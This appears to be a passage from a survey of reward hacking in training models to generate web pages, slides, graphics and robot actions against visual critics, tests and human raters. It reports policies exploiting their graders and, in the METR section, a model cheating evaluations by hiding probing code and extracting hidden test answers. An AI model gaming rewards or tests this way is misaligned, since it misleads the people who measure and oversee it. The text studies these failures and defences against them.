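Pan and colleagues see signs of reward hacking in the second and third rows. GPT-5-mini gave a higher score, by 0.025 points, to the model trained on its own scores, while GPT-5.2 and the human raters gave a higher score to the model trained on measurements. Training on GPT-5-mini's scores raised the GPT-5-mini score by 0.100 and the human rating by 0.040, while training on measurements raised them by 0.075 and 0.121.

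These differences are small, and the last row complicates the argument because that model got a higher score from GPT-5-mini than the model trained to maximize that score. A poor training signal from the critic may explain this better than exploitation does. In about 30% of the groups, the critic gave all eight slides the same score, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

The critic's main weakness was judging a slide's proportions. Slides should have a 16:9 ratio, and the human raters reported that distorted proportions affected their judgement most. GPT-5-mini detected these distortions no better than chance. Training on its scores raised the share of slides within 5% of the right ratio from 36% to 45%. Training on the measured ratio instead raised the share to 75% or 85%, depending on the normalisation.

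The policy exploited the measurements too. It used style rules that hide overflowing content to make slides the right shape, and it added textured backgrounds that the program counted as content. The researchers noticed these exploits during training and changed the rendering so that they no longer increased the reward. They had found that explicit penalties made the policy abandon whole design patterns, much as ReLook's penalty had made its policy stop requesting feedback.

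*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the same company, supports this account. The model's slide training also combined properties measured during rendering with judgements of the image, and the report shows examples of reward hacking. It states that reading the actual values from the rendered page made the evaluation robust to these tricks. The model apparently exploited the layout check and not a vision-language critic, so the case is better evidence about rendering than about critics.

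### When the picture reaches the reward in the wrong form

The viewBox setting in an SVG file defines the area to be drawn. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) at first used the policy's own viewBox to choose the resolution of the rendered image. The policy learned to set the viewBox to one unit by one, which removed most of the detail before the image was compared with the target and made the reward artificially high. Always rendering at the target's size fixed this.

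The policy also received requests in words, which it learned to write into the picture. Asked for a red suitcase, it could draw the words "a red suitcase". A reward that measures how well a picture matches a text can easily score this highly. The researchers removed text elements before rendering and added a language model as a further judge. With text removed, the reward no longer reflects whether a hotel sign has the right name on it.

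### A robot that earned rewards without finishing

The clearest example comes from robotics, because a simulator can check whether the task is done. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B classified the video as 1 (task complete) or 0 (not complete). In this experiment, it did so at every time step, and its outputs were the policy's only reward.

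The reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The critic often gave a reward too early, for instance while the arm was still lifting the nut.

The critic's error rates help to explain this. On clips from three expert demonstrations, it accepted 5.3% of those in which the nut wasn't yet on the peg (false positives), but only 0.6% of those in which it was. If these rates held throughout a 100-step episode, a robot that never finished would collect about 5.3 rewards, while one that held the finished position from the start would collect about 0.6, so training on these rewards would favor not finishing.

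A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. On another task, putting a can in its place, the critic accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips, but it also accepted every finished one.

The remedy, called Demo2Reward, rewrites the critic's instruction before training and leaves its weights unchanged. A second vision-language model sees the current instruction, a demonstration and some of the critic's mistakes, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

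share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The search tries 100 rewrites of the instruction in each of ten runs and picks the best result. For the can, the original instruction scores 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The final instruction rejects every unfinished clip and accepts 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that always led to a 0 would score almost as much, 1.000, and a run that finds one rarely recovers, so the researchers repeat the search.

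The new instructions list visible conditions, such as the nut being fully seated with no gap. Some are odd; one describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the critic identifies it that way.

In the main experiments, the critic answered only once, at the end of each episode, and the policies also learned from demonstrations. The rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the other vision-language rewards. On one of the four tasks in that comparison, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, results came close to those with the true reward. In three runs on a real robot that put a lid on a pot, the critic's reward worked about as well as a hand-written success test.

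All the unfinished clips in the demonstrations come from attempts that went on to succeed, a limitation that Gumbsch and colleagues don't discuss. Zero false positives on these clips doesn't rule out false positives on failures that no expert would produce, such as a nut balanced on the edge of the peg, and a policy in training is likely to produce such failures.

### Revision without training

A model can also exploit a judge without any change to its weights. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) used one language model to edit essays and another to score them and give feedback for the next version. Both models had the same scoring rubric, and human annotators rated the essays separately. Over repeated rounds, the judge's scores could rise without a matching rise in human ratings. The study didn't involve a visual critic.

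In a later test with slides, Pan and colleagues paired the untrained model with a vision-language critic in a system that allows up to ten rounds of revision. People rated the resulting slides 3.107, lower than the 3.314 for slides written in one pass. About 70% of the attempts ended after a single round because the critic approved the slide despite visible faults. The outside judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also gave these slides lower scores, unlike the judge in the 2024 study, which agreed with the critic. Part of the decline may come from the revision system, which also changes how the model writes slides.

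WebCatalyst's critic gave better advice. Over two rounds, it raised the untrained model's total score for games from 68.8 to 75.2, but the total fell to 74.2 in the third round. The trained model's total rose from 75.3 to 76.9 over three rounds, entirely because its aesthetics score rose from 87.5 to 91.1. Its functionality score slipped from 63.2 to 62.7. No humans rated these versions, so the test can't show whether the scores diverged from real quality.

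### The cases by what the critic failed to see

| What went unseen or counted too little | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of visual detail and features | Games, Wang and colleagues | Measured by other models |
| Whether a game responds to the player | Games, *CogEvol* | Measured by a browser program, with a small human test |
| The proportions of a slide | Slides, Pan and colleagues | Measured, with human ratings; small effect |
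| Whether the task was finished | Robot arm, Gumbsch and colleagues | Measured by the simulator |
| Decline in quality during revision | Essays, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* | Measured by human ratings; no training |
| Detail lost before the comparison | Vector graphics, *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* | Reported |
| The difference between a drawing and a caption | Vector graphics, same work | Reported |
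| Actual layout values | Slides, *GLM-5* | Reported, with examples |

The reported cases are easy to believe, since anyone can see that an image contains a caption instead of a drawing, but we can't tell from them how common the behaviour was. Among the cases that were measured, only the robot experiment tracked exact success alongside the critic's reward during training. The two studies of games rely on automatic scores for their main results. Neither estimated beforehand which flaws were most exposed to exploitation, so the developers discovered the losses only after training.

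## Visual critics compared with executable tests and human judgement

Most of the losses described so far were found by checks other than the critic that gave the reward, such as a program that operated the page or ratings from people. Tests and people can also supply the reward, but they have faults too.

| | Visual critic | Executable test | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | The screenshots, and the code if supplied | The conditions written into the test | Anything a person looks at or tries |
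| Time per judgement | Seconds | Seconds for a finished test, about a minute if a model has to write it first | About 12 seconds to choose between two screenshots, several minutes to correct one |
| Consistency | Varies with the call and the prompt | Same result each time, unless timing or the environment interferes | Experts often disagree about similar pages |
| Coverage | Everything visible, few hidden states | Narrow, but can include hidden states | Broad but shallow |
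| Typical exploit | A page that looks finished but doesn't work | Code that passes the test without doing the task | A page that makes a good first impression |

The times for tests and people come from two studies described below.

### What an executable test checks

Suppose the hotel charges €100 a night. A test books three nights and checks that the total is €300. A page that shows €200 fails, however good it looks, but a critic looking at the screenshot could easily miss the mistake.

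The test checks only its stated conditions. If it reads the total from the page's DOM, it passes even when the text is pale grey on white. Developers can write tests for contrast or overlap, but not for whether a page suits a family hotel. Tests are more useful for finding losses of function that don't show up in a visual score, as ReLook's unit tests may have done for Qwen.

A test can also check the wrong condition, rejecting correct code if it is too strict or accepting incomplete code if it is too loose. Two 2026 audits of coding benchmarks found both faults.

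### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Three engineers reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. For the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

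They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

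The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit selected tasks that a strong model found hard. Even so, 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500.

In training, such tests can add noise and also reward choices that have nothing to do with quality. If one rollout in a group happens to call its function get_annotation, as the test requires, GRPO gives it a large advantage. A model that remembers the original fix would have the same advantage. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions.

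OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks the filter had passed, so the true number could be higher.

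Some of these tests were too loose and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers identified this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so for 4.1%. Loose tests are the more dangerous kind in a reward, because a policy can learn to do only what they check. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

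### When a model attacks the test

METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI systems, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't measure the model's ability reliably. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time that people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

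| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR counts an attempt as cheating if it improves the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking the rules of the task. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

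This evaluation tested a finished model, so it doesn't show whether training on test scores taught the model to cheat. METR also notes that prompt wording can affect how often models cheat. But training on the same automatic scores would have rewarded these attempts as successes. A more accurate visual critic wouldn't help, because the problem is what the model can access from inside the test environment.

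### WebGrader: a test for every request

Writing tests by hand for thousands of different websites would take too long. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *WebGrader*, automated the work. Their grader judges a site in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request, but not the site, and lists the interactions that the request requires, such as booking a room.
2. It writes a contract for each interaction, with the starting conditions, the actions, the evidence to collect and the result that must follow.
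3. It reads the site's code and DOM to find the actual controls, and writes a Playwright script that uses them.
4. A browser runs the script and records screenshots, changes in the DOM, stored data and what remains after a reload.
5. A language model compares this record with the contract and returns *pass*, *fail* or *inconclusive*.

The list of interactions comes from the request, so a missing date field counts as a failure. In VisRL's training, the tester worked from the controls on the page, so the model was not penalized for leaving out the field.

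The recorded evidence also helps WebGrader catch misleading messages. One test site displayed a notice that it had added a record, but the table had four rows both before and after the action. WebGrader gave the site a failing grade, whereas a grader that relied on the notice would have passed it.

Chen and colleagues used the grader's own mistakes to improve it before training the policy. They collected 100 working sites and planted single faults in copies of them, which gave 778 usable faulty versions. They then ran the grader on the versions of 60 sites. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the correct answers, traced each wrong verdict to one of four causes (planning, finding the controls, collecting evidence or judging it) and proposed extra instructions, such as creating any data that a test needs before running it. A program kept an instruction only if it improved the results on 20 other sites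 without making any correct verdict wrong.

A router then selects the instructions that suit each site. Giving the model all the instructions at once hardly improved its verdicts. The researchers froze the grader after three rounds, so it doesn't change while the policy trains on it, and any loophole the policy finds will remain.

They tested four graders on the last 20 sites and 160 faulty versions of them:

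| Grader | Faults found (%) | Working sites accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 20 | 90 |
| GUI agent | 60 | 80 |
| WebGrader's script before evolution | 65 | 80 |
| WebGrader | 85 | 95 |

WebGrader missed 24 faults, including 3 of the 16 in calculations and 4 of the 19 in the links between data and what the page displays. The acceptance rate is based on only 20 working sites, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. The faults were planted, so the test doesn't measure how well WebGrader detects faults that a policy develops while training against it.

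### Training on WebGrader's verdicts

The reward combines function and appearance:

R = 0.7 × 5I + 0.3A

I is the weighted share of required interactions that pass, from 0 to 1, and A is a score for appearance from 0 to 5, given by GPT-5.4-mini. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward and with three alternatives, keeping the starting model, requests and number of rollouts the same. A GUI agent based on GPT-5.4 measured functional success on WebGen-Bench, and a second benchmark supplied fixed browser tests:

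| Reward in training | Functional success (%) | Fixed tests passed (%) | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised fine-tuning only | 33.6 | 25.6 | 2.19 |
| GUI agent | 42.0 | 33.9 | 3.15 |
| GUI agent and appearance | 42.7 | 29.3 | 3.43 |
| Script before evolution and appearance | 44.1 | 33.5 | 3.46 |
| WebGrader and appearance | 52.0 | 39.9 | 3.48 |

WebGrader's advantage over the earlier script is almost entirely functional, since appearance barely differs. The advantage is fairly credible because a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave the functional verdicts in training, and because the fixed tests and the GUI agent both rank the same reward best. Averaged by site, the gain in functional success was 5.7 points, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 9.5. This interval reflects differences between requests but not chance differences between training runs, and each reward appears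 to have had only one run.

The second and third rows show that adding appearance to the GUI agent's reward raised the appearance score by 0.28 and lowered the share of fixed tests passed by 4.5 points, while functional success rose slightly. If the fall wasn't due to chance, the policy had given up some function for better appearance, and the GUI agent missed the loss.

Inconclusive verdicts are another possible loophole. They don't count in I, so the policy could raise a page's reward by making a failing interaction hard to judge. It could rarely have done this, because only 3.1% of the 12,124 verdicts in training were inconclusive. Counting them as failures would have changed which pages scored best in about 3% of the groups.

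Better functional tests used far more computation than scoring a page's appearance. Dividing the run's totals by its 3,200 pages gives about 63,500 input tokens per page for the functional verdicts and about 1,460 for the appearance score. A complete judgement took 64 seconds on average. The rubric scoring in *PrismaCoder* is simpler, with one call for the code and one for the rendered image.

In *WebCoder*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose a type of check for each requirement. Programs check what they can test directly, a comparison with the design covers visual reproduction, and a vision-language model judges the remaining aspects of quality. The reward is the weighted total, conditional on the page rendering. On one benchmark, Vision2Web, training raised the average score from 41.1 to 62.4 and the share of projects that ran from 48.5% to 80.3%. Since projects that didn't run scored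 zero, these figures imply that the average among those that ran fell from about 85 to 78, possibly because the additional projects were harder. On the researchers' own benchmark, where nearly all projects ran even before training, the score rose from 64.8 to 72.8, which is better evidence of improved quality.

### From a failed requirement to the faulty code

A failed test lowers the reward for the whole page, even when only one line is at fault. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the grader's diagnosis to direct the training update towards that line.

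Each request comes with a rubric of separate requirements, some for the page as it loads and some for what happens after an action. A language model checks the code against them. The reward is 0 for a wrong format or an error in the source code, 0.1 for code that would fail when run, and otherwise

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P)

where P adds up the penalties for unmet requirements, up to a maximum just below 1. The model also names the code that it considers responsible for each failure. A program then adds related code, such as functions that call the faulty one.

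Suppose the booking page calculates the total without multiplying by the number of nights. Jin and colleagues multiply the page's advantage by a weight for each token, and the weight depends on whether that advantage is negative or positive:

| Part of the code | Page's advantage is −0.5 | Page's advantage is +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty calculation | −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 | +0.5 × 1 = +0.5 |
| Related code | −0.5 × 1.5 = −0.75 | +0.5 × 1 = +0.5 |
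| Everything else | −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | +0.5 × 1.2 = +0.6 |

The weights for positive advantages prevent the method from reinforcing faulty code more strongly than the rest. But if a page with a wrong calculation is better than the others in its group, training still reinforces that calculation, only slightly less than the good code around it.

The method has two further weaknesses. The grader infers the page's behaviour from the source code without using the rendered page, so it may accept code that looks right but fails in a browser. And when the fault is missing code, such as the script for a date field, there may be no tokens to assign the fault to. Wang and colleagues avoided the second problem by giving extra credit only to code that had run during a successful action, but their method doesn't locate the causes of failures.

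Jin and colleagues trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model. Its pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark for small interactive applications, rose from 26.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.3%, and its score on ArtifactsBench rose from 71.7 to 76.2. These gains come from the rubrics, the reward and the token weights together.

### Votes by people who use the page

WebDev Arena collected human judgement on a large scale. A visitor typed a request, two unnamed models each built an application, and the visitor could try both before voting for one of them or for a tie. The site turned the votes into ratings for the models. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of the votes:

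1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to 64% of the votes.

The voters wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted. A hotel manager can judge better than any outsider whether a booking page suits the hotel. But a vote doesn't include a reason, and people can vote after a glance. If an application has 20 functions, one of them broken, a voter who tries three at random has a 15% chance of finding the fault. More voters help only if they try different functions, and many will click the same large button.

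Good design can also mislead people. A tidy page with a confirmation message gives the impression that the booking went through, and few people would check whether the hotel received it. A policy trained on their votes, like one trained on screenshots, has an incentive to make the page look as if it works.

### Apple's study of designers' feedback

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, tested whether designers can teach a model more by correcting pages than by choosing between them. They recruited 21 designers at a large technology company, with between 2 and over 30 years of experience. The designers gave feedback on generated pages in four ways, spending 10.5 minutes on each:

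- ranking, or choosing the better of two screenshots
- commenting on a page in writing
- sketching, or marking parts of a screenshot and adding a note to each
- revising the page in design software

For training, the researchers needed pairs of a better and a worse page. Rankings supplied these directly, and a revision formed a pair with its original. For comments and sketches, a language model edited the page according to the feedback, and the edited version counted as the better one. Six researchers then looked at samples of the pairs, without knowing which page was supposed to be better, and chose one:

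| Feedback | Items collected | Time per item | Researchers agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2 |
| Comments | 152 | 1.5 minutes | 57.3 |
| Sketches | 181 | 1.2 minutes | 63.6 |
| Revisions | 64 | 3.5 minutes | 76.1 |

The researchers agreed with the designers' rankings no more often than by chance. This was partly because an automatic filter had already removed the worst pages, so the remaining ones were close in quality. GRPO compares pages from a single policy, which are similarly close, and this suggests that a simple human vote would also be a noisy reward for GRPO.

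Wu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback. Each started from UIClip, a small model that scores a screenshot against a description of the page. Each reward model scored many generated pages, and a 32-billion-parameter code model learned to prefer the highest-scoring page over a randomly chosen one for the same request.

In 405 blind comparisons, the code model trained with sketches did best, and revisions also helped. Comments and rankings either did not improve the model or made it slightly worse, even though rankings supplied by far the most data. In a second test, the reward model based on only 181 sketched pages also improved two other code models, and people preferred the better of the two to GPT-5.

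The judges were the same six researchers and saw only screenshots, so the results cover visual design, not whether the pages worked. Each code model took part in about 135 comparisons, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Training used a single batch of scored pages instead of many rounds of reinforcement learning, so the code models had little chance to exploit the reward.

### AI feedback against human feedback

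In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained language models to write summaries and chat responses, using preferences from either people or another model. Human raters liked the results about equally. These tasks involved only text, so a judge could read the whole answer, whereas a judge who sees one screenshot of a website sees only a small part of what the code does.

The Apple study contains the closest comparison for visual code. One of its code models trained on scores from the original UIClip, which had learned from artificially damaged websites and not from designers' preferences. This improved the code model's pages, probably because UIClip could detect obvious faults such as overlapping text. Adding designers' sketches to UIClip's training data improved the pages further, but adding their rankings made the pages worse than those produced with the original UIClip. UIClip is much smaller than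 the critics in recent systems, so a current vision-language model might have done better.

The main argument for replacing people with a visual critic is speed. Each update in WebGrader's training used four groups of eight pages. One designer, at 12 seconds per comparison, would need about 22 minutes to compare all 112 pairs within those groups. The entire update, including building, testing and training, took 3.4 minutes. The designer's quick choices would also not necessarily be more accurate than the critic's.

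A critic can apply the same mistaken preference to every page in a run, whereas a group of designers will differ in some of their mistakes. Designers can also produce a page that the policy would hardly ever write, which a critic that only gives scores can't do, although a critic that also gives written advice may lead the policy to one. Only people can establish whether the critic's scores match their own view of a good page. The evidence therefore supports using a critic for the thousands of routine scores, but not for the careful corrections or the final check.

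### A polished tax calculator with a wrong formula

Suppose a country taxes the first €10,000 of income at 10% and the rest at 20%. A model writes a handsome tax calculator, but above €10,000 its formula charges 20% on the whole income:

| Income | Correct tax | Tax shown |
|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | €800 | €800 |
| €10,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| €30,000 | €5,000 | €6,000 |

Suppose a generated tax calculator uses the wrong formula. A visual critic that scores a screenshot taken after the page loads sees only an empty form, so the error can't affect the score. If the screenshot shows a result of €6,000, the critic has to apply the tax rules and calculate the correct amount to detect the error. A GUI agent that checks only whether a number appears would also pass the page.

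An executable test finds the mistake if it uses an income above €10,000 and the correct expected answer. A test with an income of €8,000 passes despite the mistake. If a language model writes the test, the model may also misunderstand the tax rules and set the expected answer to €6,000, so the test would reject a correct calculator.

A designer would probably rate the page highly, and a voter might enter an income, see a plausible amount and be satisfied. A tax adviser would notice the error, but only if someone thought to ask one.

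Even a reward that includes the right test can favour the polished calculator with the wrong formula. Under WebGrader's scoring, a plain calculator that passes every interaction and scores 3 for appearance receives 3.5 + 0.9 = 4.4. Suppose the polished one scores 5 for appearance and fails only the calculation. With four equally weighted interactions, it receives 0.7 × 5 × 0.75 + 1.5 = 4.1, and the plain calculator wins. With ten, it receives 0.7 × 5 × 0.9 + 1.5 = 4.65, and training favours the wrong formula. The polished calculator wins whenever there are six or more equally weighted interactions. WebGrader's contracts also allow different weights, and the plain calculator would win if the calculation made up more than about 17% of the total weight.

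## Safeguards and their limits

Developers add safeguards to an imperfect reward, each aimed at a particular failure. Render gates reject pages that don't appear on screen, comparisons cancel errors that the critic makes on both pages, and reference anchors penalise a loss of visual quality. A good-looking booking page with a date field that doesn't work can pass all three, so the score can still rise while the pages get worse.

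### A different critic for the final evaluation

A common precaution is to score the finished model with a critic that wasn't used in training. If the model has learned to exploit the training critic, the new critic should not overrate the same pages, so its score should be lower than the training critic's. This assumes that the two critics err independently.

Suppose training has taught the policy to draw pictures of calendars, and the training critic accepts 90% of them. The problem is obvious if the evaluator accepts 10%, but if it accepts 85%, the evaluation seems to confirm that the policy has improved.

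Judges of text share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and measured ρ, the average correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. They convert it into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

On the same 400 pairs of answers, the results were:

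| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| The six frontier and five open-weight models together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 of 11 |

The three judges from different companies shared more errors than the three from Google, and were all wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Errors were less correlated between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge, at only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were wrong about a third of the time, which makes them poor final evaluators.

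In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only about 2.2 independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A judge can also share errors with the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because both give the same wrong answers. ReLook's main training run used a critic and a policy from the same provider, both Qwen models.

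No published study appears to have measured how strongly errors correlate between critics of rendered pages, but vision-language judges do share weaknesses. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) reviews evidence that they favour the more informative of two answers even when it contradicts the image. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two judges reliably rejected an answer that misread an image only if its written reasoning was also faulty. In about half or more of their errors, the judge read the image correctly when asked about it directly. A convincing label or plausible code could similarly mislead several web critics at once.

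A separate judge can still catch exploitation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring the answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A fixed bias in either judge would shift all its scores by the same amount, so it can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet's errors might have changed as the answers did, but the answers had also become more formulaic.

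Policies can also exploit a separate judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes a policy trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policy's outputs also received inflated scores from the "gold" judge meant to measure true quality, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

So a fall in the separate judge's score is good evidence of exploitation, but a rise is only weak evidence that there is none. The evidence is stronger if the evaluator also uses different information from the training critic. A second critic given the same screenshot can't detect a broken date field either, however different its training was. Shared criteria cause a similar problem. The same review reports a case where a strong judge showed no growing error on the training rubric, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's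 answers on 78.4% of prompts. Browser tests like WebGrader's, or people using the page, are more independent of the training critic than another company's model.

### Several critics in the reward

If one critic has a blind spot, another may cover it, so developers can combine several in the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement. The table applies them to three invented booking pages, with a multiple of 0.5:

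| Page | Scores from three critics | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, works | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Photograph covers the button, one critic notices | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Dead date field, no critic notices | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the critics' scores ranks the page with the covered button above the working page. The two cautious rules correct this, but all three rules rank the page with the broken date field first because the critics' scores for it agree.

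In a study of text models, Coste and colleagues treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained five smaller models on its preferences, using the same data but different random seeds. When they used the five models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented any decline in true reward. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

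Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models and turned each into five reward models, all with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data. When one reward model picked the best of many answers, others built on the same language model also overrated its choice, while those built on different language models rated it much lower. For summaries, an ensemble of reward models built on five different language models beat the starting policy's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on the same language model and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data.

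The researchers then read the outputs and found habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. The share of chat answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%, and summaries doubled in length. This probably happened because the members all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs unlike their training data. Averaging their scores removes only the errors they don't share.

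*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards for beauty, human preference and matching the request, and found that all of them gave high scores to images with unrealistic artifacts. Adding a reward model trained to detect artifacts reduced the problem. A critic chosen to cover a specific weakness may therefore help more than several general ones, but only if the weakness is already known.

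### What a KL penalty can limit

A KL penalty limits good changes to a model as well as bad ones, so it can hurt performance. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, preventing overoptimization of a single reward model required a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With conservative ensembles of reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in coding. Without a penalty, the trained model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases. A stronger KL penalty suppressed exploitation mostly by preventing useful learning, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

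A KL penalty is also weakest against flaws that are already common in the policy's output. If training makes a flaw universal and changes nothing else, the resulting divergence is ln(1 ÷ p), where p is the share of pages that originally had the flaw. The divergence is 3.2 for a dead date field that started on 4% of pages, and 13.8 for a trick that the starting model would try once in a million pages.

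### When to stop if only the proxy is visible

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before quality declines. It doesn't prevent a flaw that spreads from the first step, and it doesn't fix the critic. The main difficulty is choosing when to stop. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the training judge's score rose both before and after step 240, so nothing in its curve indicated that training should stop there.

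*EvalStop* (2026) compared automatic rules for stopping training jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones. A rule based on an outside evaluation ended 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped had a real problem. Such a rule depends on an evaluation that the policy hasn't learned to satisfy.

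Some warning signs are visible in the reward itself. In *Cooper* (2025), which trained models on mathematics, the reward from a fixed reward model jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, as accuracy fell from 58% to below 52%. *RewardDance* (2025), on image and video generation, treats a shrinking spread of rewards as a sign that the policy has settled on uniform outputs that score well. A sudden jump in reward or a shrinking spread is a good reason to look at the generated pages, but both could also appear when a policy has mastered an easy task.

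Developers who have only the proxy score cannot reliably tell when to stop training. The best they can do is set a limit in advance, based on an earlier run that people checked, and save checkpoints often. Even occasional outside measurements are much better. The directions of the proxy and outside curves are more informative than the distance between them, because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, that distance changes with the proxy's units.

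Yang and colleagues also tried to slow the decline by randomly omitting 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a question were scored against the same reduced list, which kept comparisons within the group fair. By step 600, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without this *dropout*, and 16.4 to 18 points with it. All the runs peaked at similar levels near step 200, so stopping there would have preserved much more quality than dropout did.

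### Updating the critic

*CoRe* (2026), on video generation, argues that a fixed reward model fails mainly because it gets no supervision on the new outputs that training produces, not because it was inaccurate to begin with. *CoRe* therefore keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's current samples. *Cooper* does something similar for mathematics, where the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58%, without the collapse seen with a fixed reward model.

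Mathematical answers can be checked by rule, so a collapse in accuracy is easy to see. For a booking page, someone has to supply new labels for the critic. Labels from people or browser tests teach the critic something new, while labels from another vision-language model teach it to miss the same errors that model misses.

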